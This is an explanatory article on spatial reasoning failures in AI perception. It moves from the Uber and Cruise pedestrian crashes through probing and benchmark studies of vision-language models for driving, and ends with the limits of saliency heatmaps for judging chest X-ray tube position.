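A second position error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not recognize the taxi's position as a suitable stopping place. With a correct map, the taxi might have stayed still even after the software misclassified the impact.

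A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, which made its wheels turn at different rates. The software treated this as a vehicle fault, and the taxi eventually stopped. Koopman notes that the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote centre had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving.

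### The recall and its estimate

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. The recall is number 23-02 at Cruise and 23E-086 at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to the report, the defect may make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still. This could happen when the car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path.

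Cruise searched past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the problem could recur. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over five million miles is about 5% to 39%, so one crash is not enough to tell which end of the range is more accurate.

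An event that rare still matters for a large fleet. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios. A fleet with Cruise's defect would have between two and 20 such collisions over that distance. Waymo uses different software, so this only illustrates the scale.

In the recall, Cruise updated its collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary after the October impact. The recall covers only what happens after a collision and mentions no change to how the software responds when two other road users are about to collide.

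Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, two days after California suspended its permits. The state accused the company of failing to disclose that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise later announced a new role of chief safety officer and confirmed that its chief executive and several other leaders had left.

### Context in Tempe, position in San Francisco

The Tempe crash was mainly an error of context. Uber's sensors located the woman well before impact, but the software wrongly predicted her movement from the lane she was in and did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. More accurate position measurements would not have corrected either assumption.

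In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi dragged the woman because its software misjudged where she and the taxi were. It placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Exponent ruled out the software's unstable classification of the woman as a contributing factor in the response after the impact, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

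The distinction does not cover everything that went wrong. The San Francisco crash also involved a failure of context before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise's software had predicted her path and the Nissan's, but it did not treat a likely collision between them in the next lane as a danger. Both companies' systems also lost information about a person they had already detected. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes how Cruise's software lost track of the woman in San Francisco after the Nissan hit her.

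Uber's change addressed that problem by keeping an object's history when its label changes. But after an impact, a person's earlier path may no longer indicate where they are. Koopman therefore recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

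## How vision-language models judge position in traffic scenes

A car can use a vision-language model (VLM) as an adviser or let it plan the path itself. An adviser interprets the scene and passes a high-level decision, such as giving way to an oncoming car, to a separate planner that works out the exact path. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on both designs. A VLM that plans the path can write it out as text or use an added network that outputs it directly as numbers.

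### Which uses are on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis use a VLM to help interpret traffic scenes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, where the VLM supplies a "hint" about what the signals mean. Waymo says a VLM is too slow to control a moving car directly and, by itself, judges space too poorly. The faster part of the system therefore handles the immediate driving, and a separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. An earlier Waymo post describes a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are still clear, where the VLM can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. In both examples the VLM mainly contributes context, and the car does not depend on it for exact positions.

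The Chinese car maker Li Auto has moved from pairing a VLM with a driving network towards using a single model. It released the paired system to customers in October 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024). Its newer system is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM extended to output driving actions. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes one model for perception, prediction and planning that uses lidar as well as cameras. In September 2026 the company began sending a new version to the cars of nearly one million existing users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

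XPeng, another Chinese maker, scheduled the release of its second-generation VLA for late March 2026 (Monika, *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*). CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen becomes XPENG's first customer for VLA 2.0 intelligent driving system* (2026) describes a model that goes from images to driving decisions without an intermediate language step. Both makers' systems assist a human driver, who has to be ready to take over.

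Other uses are still research. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes EMMA as a path-planning model adapted from Google's Gemini that takes navigation instructions as well as camera images. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) reports on three researchers who had general-purpose language models drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. GPT-6 did best, but the car moved in short lurches.

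### Finding where a relation gets lost

If a VLM wrongly answers that a truck is indicating left, the answer doesn't show which part of the model failed. In most open VLMs, a vision encoder turns each image patch into a list of numbers, and a projector converts these lists into a form that the language model can use. The information about the indicator could disappear in any of these three parts, or it could reach the language model and still not produce the right word.

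Theodoridis and colleagues looked for the stage with counterfactual images, identical except in one respect. Real traffic scenes that match this closely are hard to find, so the researchers generated the images in a driving simulator. To test presence and count, they varied whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present and how many there were, up to four. For spatial relations, they changed which of a truck's indicators was on or which side of the road a pedestrian walked on. For orientation, they turned a pedestrian or a bicycle to face left or right. They placed the objects between 5 and 50 metres away and made 500 images for each possible answer at each distance.

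The study tested five vision-language models (VLMs), one of them in two versions. Each had fewer than four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models are hard to run on the computers in cars. Three of the models were general-purpose, VST had extra training on spatial tasks, and DriveFusionQA had extra training on driving.

At every layer of each model, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and picks an answer. They tested it on images from a simulated town left out of its training data. If the probe picks the right answer, the activations at that layer must vary consistently with the one thing that changed in the image.

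To compare questions with two and five possible answers, they rescaled each probe's accuracy *a* using the accuracy of guessing, *c*:

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Guessing then scores zero. On a two-way question, an accuracy of 95% becomes 90%.

### Why averaging discards position

Storing every patch's list of numbers for thousands of images and dozens of layers would have taken too much space, so Theodoridis and colleagues pooled the lists. In average pooling, they replaced all the patches' lists with one list of their averages.

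Suppose an image has only two patches, one for each side of a truck, and the encoder outputs 1 for a lit indicator and 0 for an unlit one. The patch values are (1, 0) when the left indicator is on and (0, 1) when the right one is on. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so no probe using the average could tell which indicator is lit. The average would differ only if the encoder had already encoded something like "left indicator lit" in a patch's own numbers.

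The researchers therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and concatenated the two results, which keeps (1, 0) distinct from (0, 1) in the example. If a probe fails on the overall average but succeeds on the two halves, the encoder has kept the layout of the scene but does not represent the relation explicitly. The language model would still have to infer the relation from the layout.

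### What the probes could read

An object's presence was the easiest thing for the probes to detect. By the middle to late layers of the vision encoder, they were almost perfect at 5 to 20 metres, but they did worse at 30 to 50 metres, where objects look small. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covered 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, and a barrel only 34 by 43.

Probes on the overall averages scored close to zero for the truck's indicators throughout the vision encoder. When the two halves were kept separate, the rescaled score at 5 metres rose to about 85% for the model Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL. In the middle of the language model, the score for the overall averages at short range jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers. The language model apparently used the preserved layout to determine which side was lit. At 20 metres or more, the encoder retained too little information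 for this to work.

The pedestrian's side of the road was easier to detect, perhaps because a pedestrian is larger than an indicator light and probably more common in the training images. In the vision encoder, probes on the overall averages reached at most about 76%, and only at short distances. Averaging each half of the image separately made the probes nearly perfect at those distances. The relation was again easier to detect in the language model, this time at longer distances too.

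Results were worst for orientation. Probes using the overall averages could not satisfactorily determine which way a pedestrian faced at any layer of any model. Probes could partly determine a bicycle's direction when it was nearby, but at 20 metres or more, even those that kept the halves separate scored close to zero. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so a planner that relied only on such a model for a cyclist's direction would get it very late.

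### Two failures with different repairs

Theodoridis and colleagues then compared the models' answers with what a probe could read from the last layer, at the position from which the model predicts its next word. The table gives ordinary accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The pedestrian was 10 metres away, and the other objects were 5 metres away.

| Model | Truck's indicator: answer | Truck's indicator: probe | Pedestrian's side: answer | Pedestrian's side: probe | Bicycle's direction: answer | Bicycle's direction: probe |
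|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.8% | 49% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 97.9% | 50% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 75.0% |
| VST, supervised training | 58% | 98.1% | 99% | 99.9% | 49% | 85.5% |
| VST, reinforcement learning | 81% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 38% | 87.0% |
| DriveFusionQA | 50% | 89.2% | 63% | 99.0% | 50% | 79.4% |

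A failure is called perceptual when a linear probe cannot read the information from the model's last layer, and cognitive when the probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly. InternVL3.5 had a clear cognitive failure on the truck's indicators, where the probe was right 99.9% of the time and the model did no better than chance. DriveFusionQA, the model trained for driving, gave the worst answers about which side the pedestrian was on, although a probe could read this almost perfectly.

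A better vision encoder might fix a perceptual failure, but it would not help InternVL3.5 with the indicators, because the model had already encoded that information. InternVL3.5 would need different training to learn which words go with what it has encoded. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test either fix.

Calling a failure "perceptual" can also blame the wrong part of the model. At 5 metres, the vision encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL kept some information about which way a pedestrian faced, but the language model failed to turn it into a usable form. The layer-by-layer results therefore point to a problem in the language model, though results from the last layer alone would suggest replacing the encoder.

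Some cognitive failures may come from how a model chooses words. Its vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, and if the probability for "two" is split among variants such as "tw", a wrong answer can end up with the highest probability. Training a small classifier on the probabilities of a few such words closed much of the gap in some cases and did nothing in others.

The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Ovis2.5 was always right about the indicator when the prompt listed the possible answers and asked for one word. Its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities it gave to "left" and "right". GPT-4o's answers about CT slices were similarly sensitive to wording, but outsiders can't inspect its activations to find out which kind of failure it had.

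### What a linear probe cannot establish

A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing. The activations may hold it in a more complicated pattern than a weighted sum can pick up, or pooling may have removed it. The last layer is an exception, because the model applies only weighted sums after it and so couldn't use a more complicated pattern either.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, since researchers train the probe separately and it may rely on something the model ignores. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore added the probe's weights to the activations while the models described an image. In 88% to 100% of the usable cases, depending on the model, this moved the pedestrian to the other side of the road in the description and left the rest accurate. The method worked in 77% to 100% of cases for the truck's indicator, but it did not work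 for orientation.

That is good evidence that these activations can influence the output, but the researchers tried five strengths for each image and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing a description this way also doesn't show that the model relied on the same activations when it answered the original question.

The probes could also have learned quirks of the simulator. On real photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away, they identified whether pedestrians were present with 82% to 98% accuracy and how many there were with 62% to 90%. The researchers had no matching real photographs for the truck's indicators or the pedestrian's side of the road, so the results for relations come only from simulated images.

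### When the images do not show enough

Some questions about a traffic scene can't be answered from the images, and the right response is to say so. For example, a single frame can show a car clearly without showing whether it is moving. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) test whether models recognise such cases.

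The DriveAnswer benchmark has 20,151 questions about real driving scenes. Each question comes in two versions with the same correct answer. One version includes all the camera views and moments needed to answer it. The other leaves out something essential, such as the earlier frames that would reveal motion, though the object the question is about often remains visible. The model should answer the first version and decline to answer the second.

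The main test used 2,830 questions about position, the road map, motion, changes over time, and objects the model has to follow across moments or cameras.

| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Answered without enough evidence | Handled both versions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
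| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

Qwen3-VL's results suggest that it tends to answer certain kinds of question whatever the images show. It was right on 54.8% of the complete versions and declined 49.3% of the incomplete ones. If the two were unrelated, it would have handled both versions correctly on

0.548 × 0.493 ≈ 27%

of the questions, but it managed only 17.4%. The questions it got right were therefore often the ones it also answered without the evidence.

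Motion was the clearest case. Qwen3-VL answered 83.2% of the motion questions correctly when it had the evidence, but handled both versions correctly on only 1.1%, so it declined the incomplete version of only about one in 77 questions it could otherwise answer. It correctly marked all the relevant evidence for 52% of the motion questions, so the problem was not a failure to find the right object. A planner that received a confident "stationary" in such a case would have the same problem as Uber's software in Tempe, which treated a walking woman as static after discarding her earlier positions.

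Training on this task helped a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen3-VL on about 13,000 question pairs from other scenes. The rate of answers given without enough evidence fell to 0.4% for Gemma and 1.7% for Qwen3-VL, and both models handled more than 80% of the pairs correctly. Some of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark removes evidence, since the same procedure produced the training and test pairs. A car's cameras can lose evidence in other ways, such as through glare or dirt.

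The training taught Qwen3-VL when to hold back an answer, but not how to better locate the evidence the answer depends on. The share of questions for which it marked every necessary object fell from 47.4% to 43.2%, and rose to 72.4% only after the researchers added separate training in marking objects.

### Predicting a scene after something moves

Driving also requires predicting how objects will be positioned relative to each other. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tests this with 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes. The model receives pictures of a room and a text description of an object moving, turning or disappearing, and must predict the new spatial relations without seeing the changed room. Some questions instead rotate the whole room, and others leave it unchanged as a baseline.

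The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people. Six models with special training in spatial tasks scored 26% to 29%, close to the 25.9% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy was about 67% on unchanged rooms and 69% when the whole room rotated, but fell to 45% when a single object changed. Moving one object may be harder because the model has to update some spatial relations and keep the rest, as when one car changes lane.

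In a further test of six models, Li and colleagues supplied the room's three-dimensional layout as text. This raised the commercial models' scores by an average of 30.7 percentage points and the general open models' scores by 10.9. These models could apparently work out much of the new arrangement from the measurements, but had trouble getting the measurements from pictures. Pictures or videos of the predicted result, made by other AI models, helped much less.

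The spatial specialists did slightly worse with the added text, so measurements only help a model that can use them.

SpaceCast-Bench specifies what will move and how. In path prediction, a driving system has to predict whether a cyclist will turn at all. The benchmark also has no traffic, signals or time pressure. A high score would show that a model has one skill that driving requires, but not that it could predict traffic.

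### From small and general models to cars on the road

Results from small models probably understate what the largest VLMs can do. *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs with multiple-choice questions about cluttered real photographs averaging 21 objects each. Within the InternVL3.5 family, accuracy rose from 33.7% for the two-billion-parameter version to 54.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, the highest score of any model tested. People scored 87.6%. Most of the VLMs that Deng and colleagues tested scored over 90% on basic relations within a single image, so much of the difficulty in *SpatiaLab* may come from crowded scenes and questions that take several steps. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

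A driving model has to run quickly on the car's own computer, so a car maker can't just install the largest one. Waymo trains large models, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour on the road. Li Auto used the same technique, called distillation, to bring its update to existing cars. Neither company's account shows how well the smaller models preserve judgements about position.

The right training can also improve small models a lot. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and raised its SpaceCast-Bench score from 34.0% to 65.7%, above the best model without that training. General training on driving is less reliable, since DriveFusionQA showed much the same encoding pattern as the other models in the probing study. A deployed model's performance on a relation probably depends more on whether its training covered that relation than on whether its maker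 calls it a driving model.

Deployed systems have better inputs than the models in these tests. Theodoridis and colleagues showed each model one simulated camera image, while Waymo's cars measure distance with lidar and track objects over time. In SpaceCast-Bench, models did better when given written measurements, which suggests that data like Waymo's could prevent many position errors, provided the model has learned to use it.

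The two kinds of failure also have different implications for models that go directly from images to driving actions. Such a model doesn't have to choose between the words "left" and "right", so InternVL3.5's trouble with the indicators might not affect it, though it could fail to connect the same information with the correct steering. Losing a cyclist's direction in the vision encoder would harm both this design and a vision-language model, because the later stages wouldn't receive that information.

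The makers' published results don't show how often the models in their cars misjudge where something is or which way it is heading. XPeng says its new model increased the average distance between driver takeovers on complex roads 13-fold, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026). That suggests a large overall improvement, but drivers take over for many reasons, and the figure doesn't measure these errors separately.

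## Why a heatmap cannot show which relation a model used

Probing a model requires hundreds of matched images and access to the model's activations. People who check a single output usually get a heatmap instead. A heatmap can colour the tip of a breathing tube and the carina without showing whether the model measured the distance between them. This limitation comes from how programs calculate the colours.

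### Heatmaps from gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one number in its input or activations changes slightly. A convolutional network scans an image with small learned filters, and Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, works on the last grid of features in the network. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) apply Grad-CAM to DenseNet-121, a network they trained to classify chest X-rays.

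The network reduces a film of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 features, numbers that measure how strongly different learned patterns appear there. Write *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) for feature *k* in the cell at position (*u*, *v*), and *z* for the network's score for a finding such as pneumonia. Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight, which is the average of its gradient over the 100 cells:

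*α*ₖ = (1/100) Σ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

It then adds up the weighted features in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

The sum for *α*ₖ runs over the cells, and the sum for *L* runs over the features. Software then stretches the 10 by 10 result over the whole film and smooths it.

This grid is too coarse for judging the position of a breathing tube. If the film covers 420 mm from top to bottom, each cell covers 42 mm, but the acceptable range for the tip, 30 to 70 mm above the carina, spans only 40 mm. Tips 35 mm and 10 mm above the carina can fall in the same cell, although only the first is at a safe height.

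Even a heatmap with a finer grid would not show which relation the model used. DenseNet-121 ends by averaging each feature over the 100 cells, multiplying the averages by fixed weights and adding them up. Chapagai and colleagues point out that for such a network, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map adds up to the score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map therefore only divides the score among the cells. Because the final steps only add up the cells, they can't compare a tip in one cell with a carina in another. If the network makes that comparison, it does so in earlier layers and stores the result in one or more cells. Grad-CAM colours the cells that hold the result, which could lie at the tip, at the carina or between them.

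### Heatmaps from masking

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, divides an image into patches and makes many copies with a random selection of patches covered. It runs the model on every copy, then looks for a simple formula that predicts the results by adding up one weight for each visible patch. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, give the quantity that LIME makes as small as possible:

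Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *z* is one of the copies, *f*(*z*) is the model's score for it and *g*(*z*) is the formula's prediction. The factor *π*(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so those copies count for more. The patches with the largest weights become the coloured parts of the heatmap.

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. For a heatmap, the players are parts of the image and the winnings are the model's score. Imagine starting with everything covered and revealing the parts one at a time. The Shapley value of a part is the change in the score when that part appears, averaged over every possible order:

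*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The image has *n* parts, *S* is any set of parts that leaves out part *i*, |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only those parts are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* appear before part *i*. An image with 20 parts has more than a million combinations of visible and covered parts, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

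Unlike many other attributions, Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's score for the full image and its score for the covered one. But each part of the image gets only a single number, which can't show how much of the score came from that part's relation to another.

### What highlighting leaves out

In an example from Rabold and colleagues, a heatmap highlights a green block and a blue block. The highlighting would be the same whether the model needed only one block of each colour or needed the green block to be on top of the blue one. They also give an example from real buildings, a house with three windows side by side and a tower with three windows stacked vertically. A heatmap could highlight the three windows in each picture without showing that their arrangement separates the two classes.

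They describe two other gaps. Highlighting an eye doesn't show whether the model relied on the eye being wide open or narrowed. A heatmap could similarly colour a stopped school bus's signals without showing whether the model treated them as on or off. Highlighting also has no general way to show that something's absence mattered. The missing crosswalk in Tempe affected what Uber's software predicted, but a heatmap of that street would have had no crosswalk to colour.

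The same problem occurs with photographs of people and things. In *Explanation-based Weakly-supervised Learning of Visual Relations with Graph Networks*, Baldassarre, Smith and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to a network they had trained to recognise relations such as "wear" and "above". One picture showed a person wearing a jacket above a snowboard. The heatmap roughly showed which areas mattered, but it was hard to tell from it which item was the subject of the relation and which was the object.

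A method that first detects the objects and then attributes the output to pairs of them shows more than a pixel heatmap, because it identifies who is wearing what. But the label "wear" comes from the network itself, so the attribution still doesn't show what the network used as evidence of wearing.

### Three models with the same attributions

Even a sharp heatmap cannot show which relation a model used. For example, suppose three models each give a chest film a score of 0 or 1.

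- The safe-distance model gives 1 when the tip of the tube is a safe distance above the carina.
- The unsafe-distance model gives 1 when that distance is unsafe.
- The presence model gives 1 whenever the tip and the carina are both visible, wherever they are.

All three models give 0 if either part is covered. To explain a score of 1, we use a film with the tip at 50 mm for the safe-distance model and one with the tip at 10 mm for the unsafe-distance model. The presence model gives 1 on both.

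| Visible parts | Safe-distance model, tip at 50 mm | Unsafe-distance model, tip at 10 mm | Presence model, either film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carina only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two parts there are only two orders, so each counts for half. If the tip appears first, the score stays at 0. If it appears after the carina, the score rises from 0 to 1. The tip's Shapley value is therefore

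½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The carina gets ½ by the same calculation, and the results are the same for all three models. LIME also gives each part a weight of ½ if every copy counts equally. A perfect heatmap for any of these models would show two equally warm patches.

Attributions to single parts were bound to miss a relation, so the obvious next step is to score the parts as a pair. The pairwise interaction is the score for both parts together, minus what each achieves alone, plus the score for the covered image:

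*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(tip) − *v*(carina) + *v*(neither) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

This is again the same for all three models.

Interaction scores distinguish a model that needs both parts from one that needs only one, no matter which. A model that outputs 1 if at least one of the two parts is visible also has Shapley values of ½ and ½, but its interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. However, the interaction doesn't distinguish a model that checks for a safe distance from one that checks for an unsafe distance, or from one that ignores distance.

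The three columns of the table are identical, so any formula applied to those four results gives the same score for each column. Covering a part removes it but leaves everything else where it was, so the distance never takes another value.

Gradient methods don't use these four results, so the table doesn't directly apply to them, but they can run into the same problem. Suppose each model scores an image by multiplying the strength of the tip's signal by the strength of the carina's when its condition on distance holds. If both signals are 1, the gradient for each is also 1 in all three models. More complicated networks could have different gradients, but a reader couldn't tell which colours meant "safe distance" and which meant "both visible".

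Telling the models apart requires changing the distance. If the tip moves from 50 mm to 10 mm and nothing else changes, the safe-distance model's output goes from 1 to 0, the unsafe-distance model's goes from 0 to 1, and the presence model's stays at 1. Comparing outputs on many real films with different distances gives similar evidence, although those films also differ in other ways. Both methods rely on the outputs, not the heatmaps.

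On real films, covering part of the image can accidentally change a distance. If a grey square hides the last centimetre of a tube whose tip is at 28 mm, the tube appears to end at 38 mm, and a model that measures distance may switch from "too low" to "safe". The heatmap would then colour the end of the tube, but it would colour the same place if the model only needed to see a tip.

A heatmap can still make some explanations less likely. If the score stays at 1 with the carina covered, the carina gets an attribution of 0, and the model probably did not measure the distance to it. However, the model could have estimated the carina's position from the surrounding anatomy and used that to measure the distance.

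### A doctor can judge the distance without help

For a single film, it may not matter that a heatmap leaves out the relation if the reader can supply it. A radiologist who sees the tip and the carina marked can judge the distance between them, compare it with the model's prediction and overrule the model. GE's feeding-tube software works in much the same way, since it marks the structures and leaves the judgement to the reader.

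But the radiologist's check shows whether the verdict is right, not how the model reached it. Suppose a hospital uses the presence model and reads its score of 1 as "safe". Among 100 patients, 90 have well-placed tubes, and the model gives each the right verdict with a heatmap over the right two places. A radiologist who checked 20 of those films would find nothing wrong. The model would also call the ten misplaced tubes safe, with heatmaps that looked just as sensible.

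The reply therefore works if somebody measures the distance on every film, but then the model's output adds little. It doesn't help an engineer or regulator decide whether the model will be right on films that nobody has measured. It also assumes that the heatmap marks the tip and the carina accurately, an assumption that researchers have tested.

### Tests on models with known rules

Most tests of heatmaps compare them with the region a person would expect the model to use. A faithful heatmap fails such a test if the model relies on something else, such as the player and the glove when it recognises a baseball bat.

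Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoided this by building models whose rules they knew. Their 64-by-64-pixel images contained up to three objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They set the training labels so that the network had to learn a particular rule, then tested the network on new images of every type. Accuracy was at least 90% for each type and usually close to 100%.

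Two of the rules were simple and depended on one object, such as "1 if the large box is present". The other five were complex and depended on several objects. One of these gave 1 only if both boxes were present, which is the presence model from the example above. Under another, the answer depended on the small box if the large box was present, and on the letter if it was not.

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods, some in several versions. They counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its attribution lay on the objects the rule used. On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every type of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Adding an irrelevant object to an image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the model's rule had not changed.

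Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only one method succeeded on all types of image under any complex rule, and it did so only for the rule requiring both boxes. Under the rule that switched between the small box and the letter, most methods worked when only the letter mattered, but all of them failed on images with the large box.

The heatmaps also looked alike across rules. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, coloured practically every object in every image. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for a model whose rule did not depend on it there. No one could have worked out from these heatmaps alone which of the seven rules a network had learned.

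These results are worse for heatmaps than the three-model example, which assumed that the attributions would at least land on the right parts. None of the rules involved distance or direction, so the networks had a simpler task than a model that checks a tube. The images were also plain, with white shapes on black, and the methods did even worse when the researchers used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. However, the networks were small and had learned artificial rules, so the exact success rates may not carry over to a hospital system.

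Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) also tested pairwise scores in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They trained small networks on short lists of numbers, with labels that followed the logical rules "and", "or", and "exactly one". Each list included some numbers that had no effect on the label, so a good method should score every necessary number above them.

None of the 14 methods managed this consistently, even on networks that made no mistakes on the test data. The best, Integrated Gradients, put at least one necessary number below an irrelevant one in about 26% of cases, and the worst did so in 53%. "Exactly one" rules were a general problem. Pairwise scores helped distinguish some of the logical rules, just as the interaction in the example separates "both" from "either". But a rule about exactly one of four inputs can need scores for all four together, which are harder to calculate and to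 read.

Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that heatmaps often work on photographs because recognising an object mostly involves "and" and "or", meaning that certain parts have to appear together, in any of several places. That seems plausible for finding a dog in a picture. But whether a tube is in a safe position depends on a measurement between two parts that are nearly always both in the image.

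### Heatmaps against radiologists

Nobody knows what rule a model uses on real chest X-rays, so researchers test whether the heatmap marks the right place, which is easier. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the findings and marked the single point that best represented each one, to provide a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

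They measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the heatmap, or the point the radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline.

All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, which are often small, the hit rate was 66% lower. However, Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

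The category closest to the tube-checking problem is "support devices", which includes breathing tubes, feeding tubes, catheters and pacemakers. The network was very good at recognising that a film contained one, with an AUC of 0.969. Its heatmaps were among the worst:

| Support devices | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference outline | 0.163 | Not compared here |
| Hit rate | 0.355 | Above 0.9 |

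The overlap is low partly because the heatmap's cells are large. A tube 10 mm wide fills less than a quarter of the width of a 42 mm cell, so a heatmap that coloured exactly the right cells could still have an overlap below 0.25. Cell size doesn't excuse the low hit rate, because the hottest point only had to land somewhere on a device, and it missed in almost two out of three cases.

Even a hit would be of limited use for judging position. A heatmap scored a hit if it marked any point on any device, so marking a breathing tube in the neck, far above its tip, would count. The benchmark did not test whether a heatmap marked the tip, and it did not include the carina as a target. The hit rate of 0.355 therefore probably overestimates how often a doctor could use such a heatmap to find the end of a tube.

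Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmap method or the network caused the poor hit rate. The network might have recognised the devices correctly while Grad-CAM marked the wrong place. Or the network might have relied on something else, such as signs that the film was taken with a portable machine in intensive care, and Grad-CAM might have shown this accurately. A poor hit rate is still a reason to distrust the combination of network and heatmap.

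### Newer models for chest X-rays

Newer types of model have not produced better heatmaps for tubes. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of outlined films to test seven vision-language models that match images with short texts. The heatmaps showed how strongly each part of the film matched the name of a finding. For support devices, the hottest point landed on a device in 18.5% of cases for the best model, CARZero, and 2.6% for the two worst. CARZero reached 86.6% for an enlarged heart, which is large and always in about the same place.

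These hit rates are not directly comparable with Grad-CAM's 35.5%, because none of the seven models had specific training in classifying these findings. Across the models, better recognition was associated with better heatmaps. But Luo and colleagues found that this did not hold for small findings, which a model could recognise well while still marking the wrong place.

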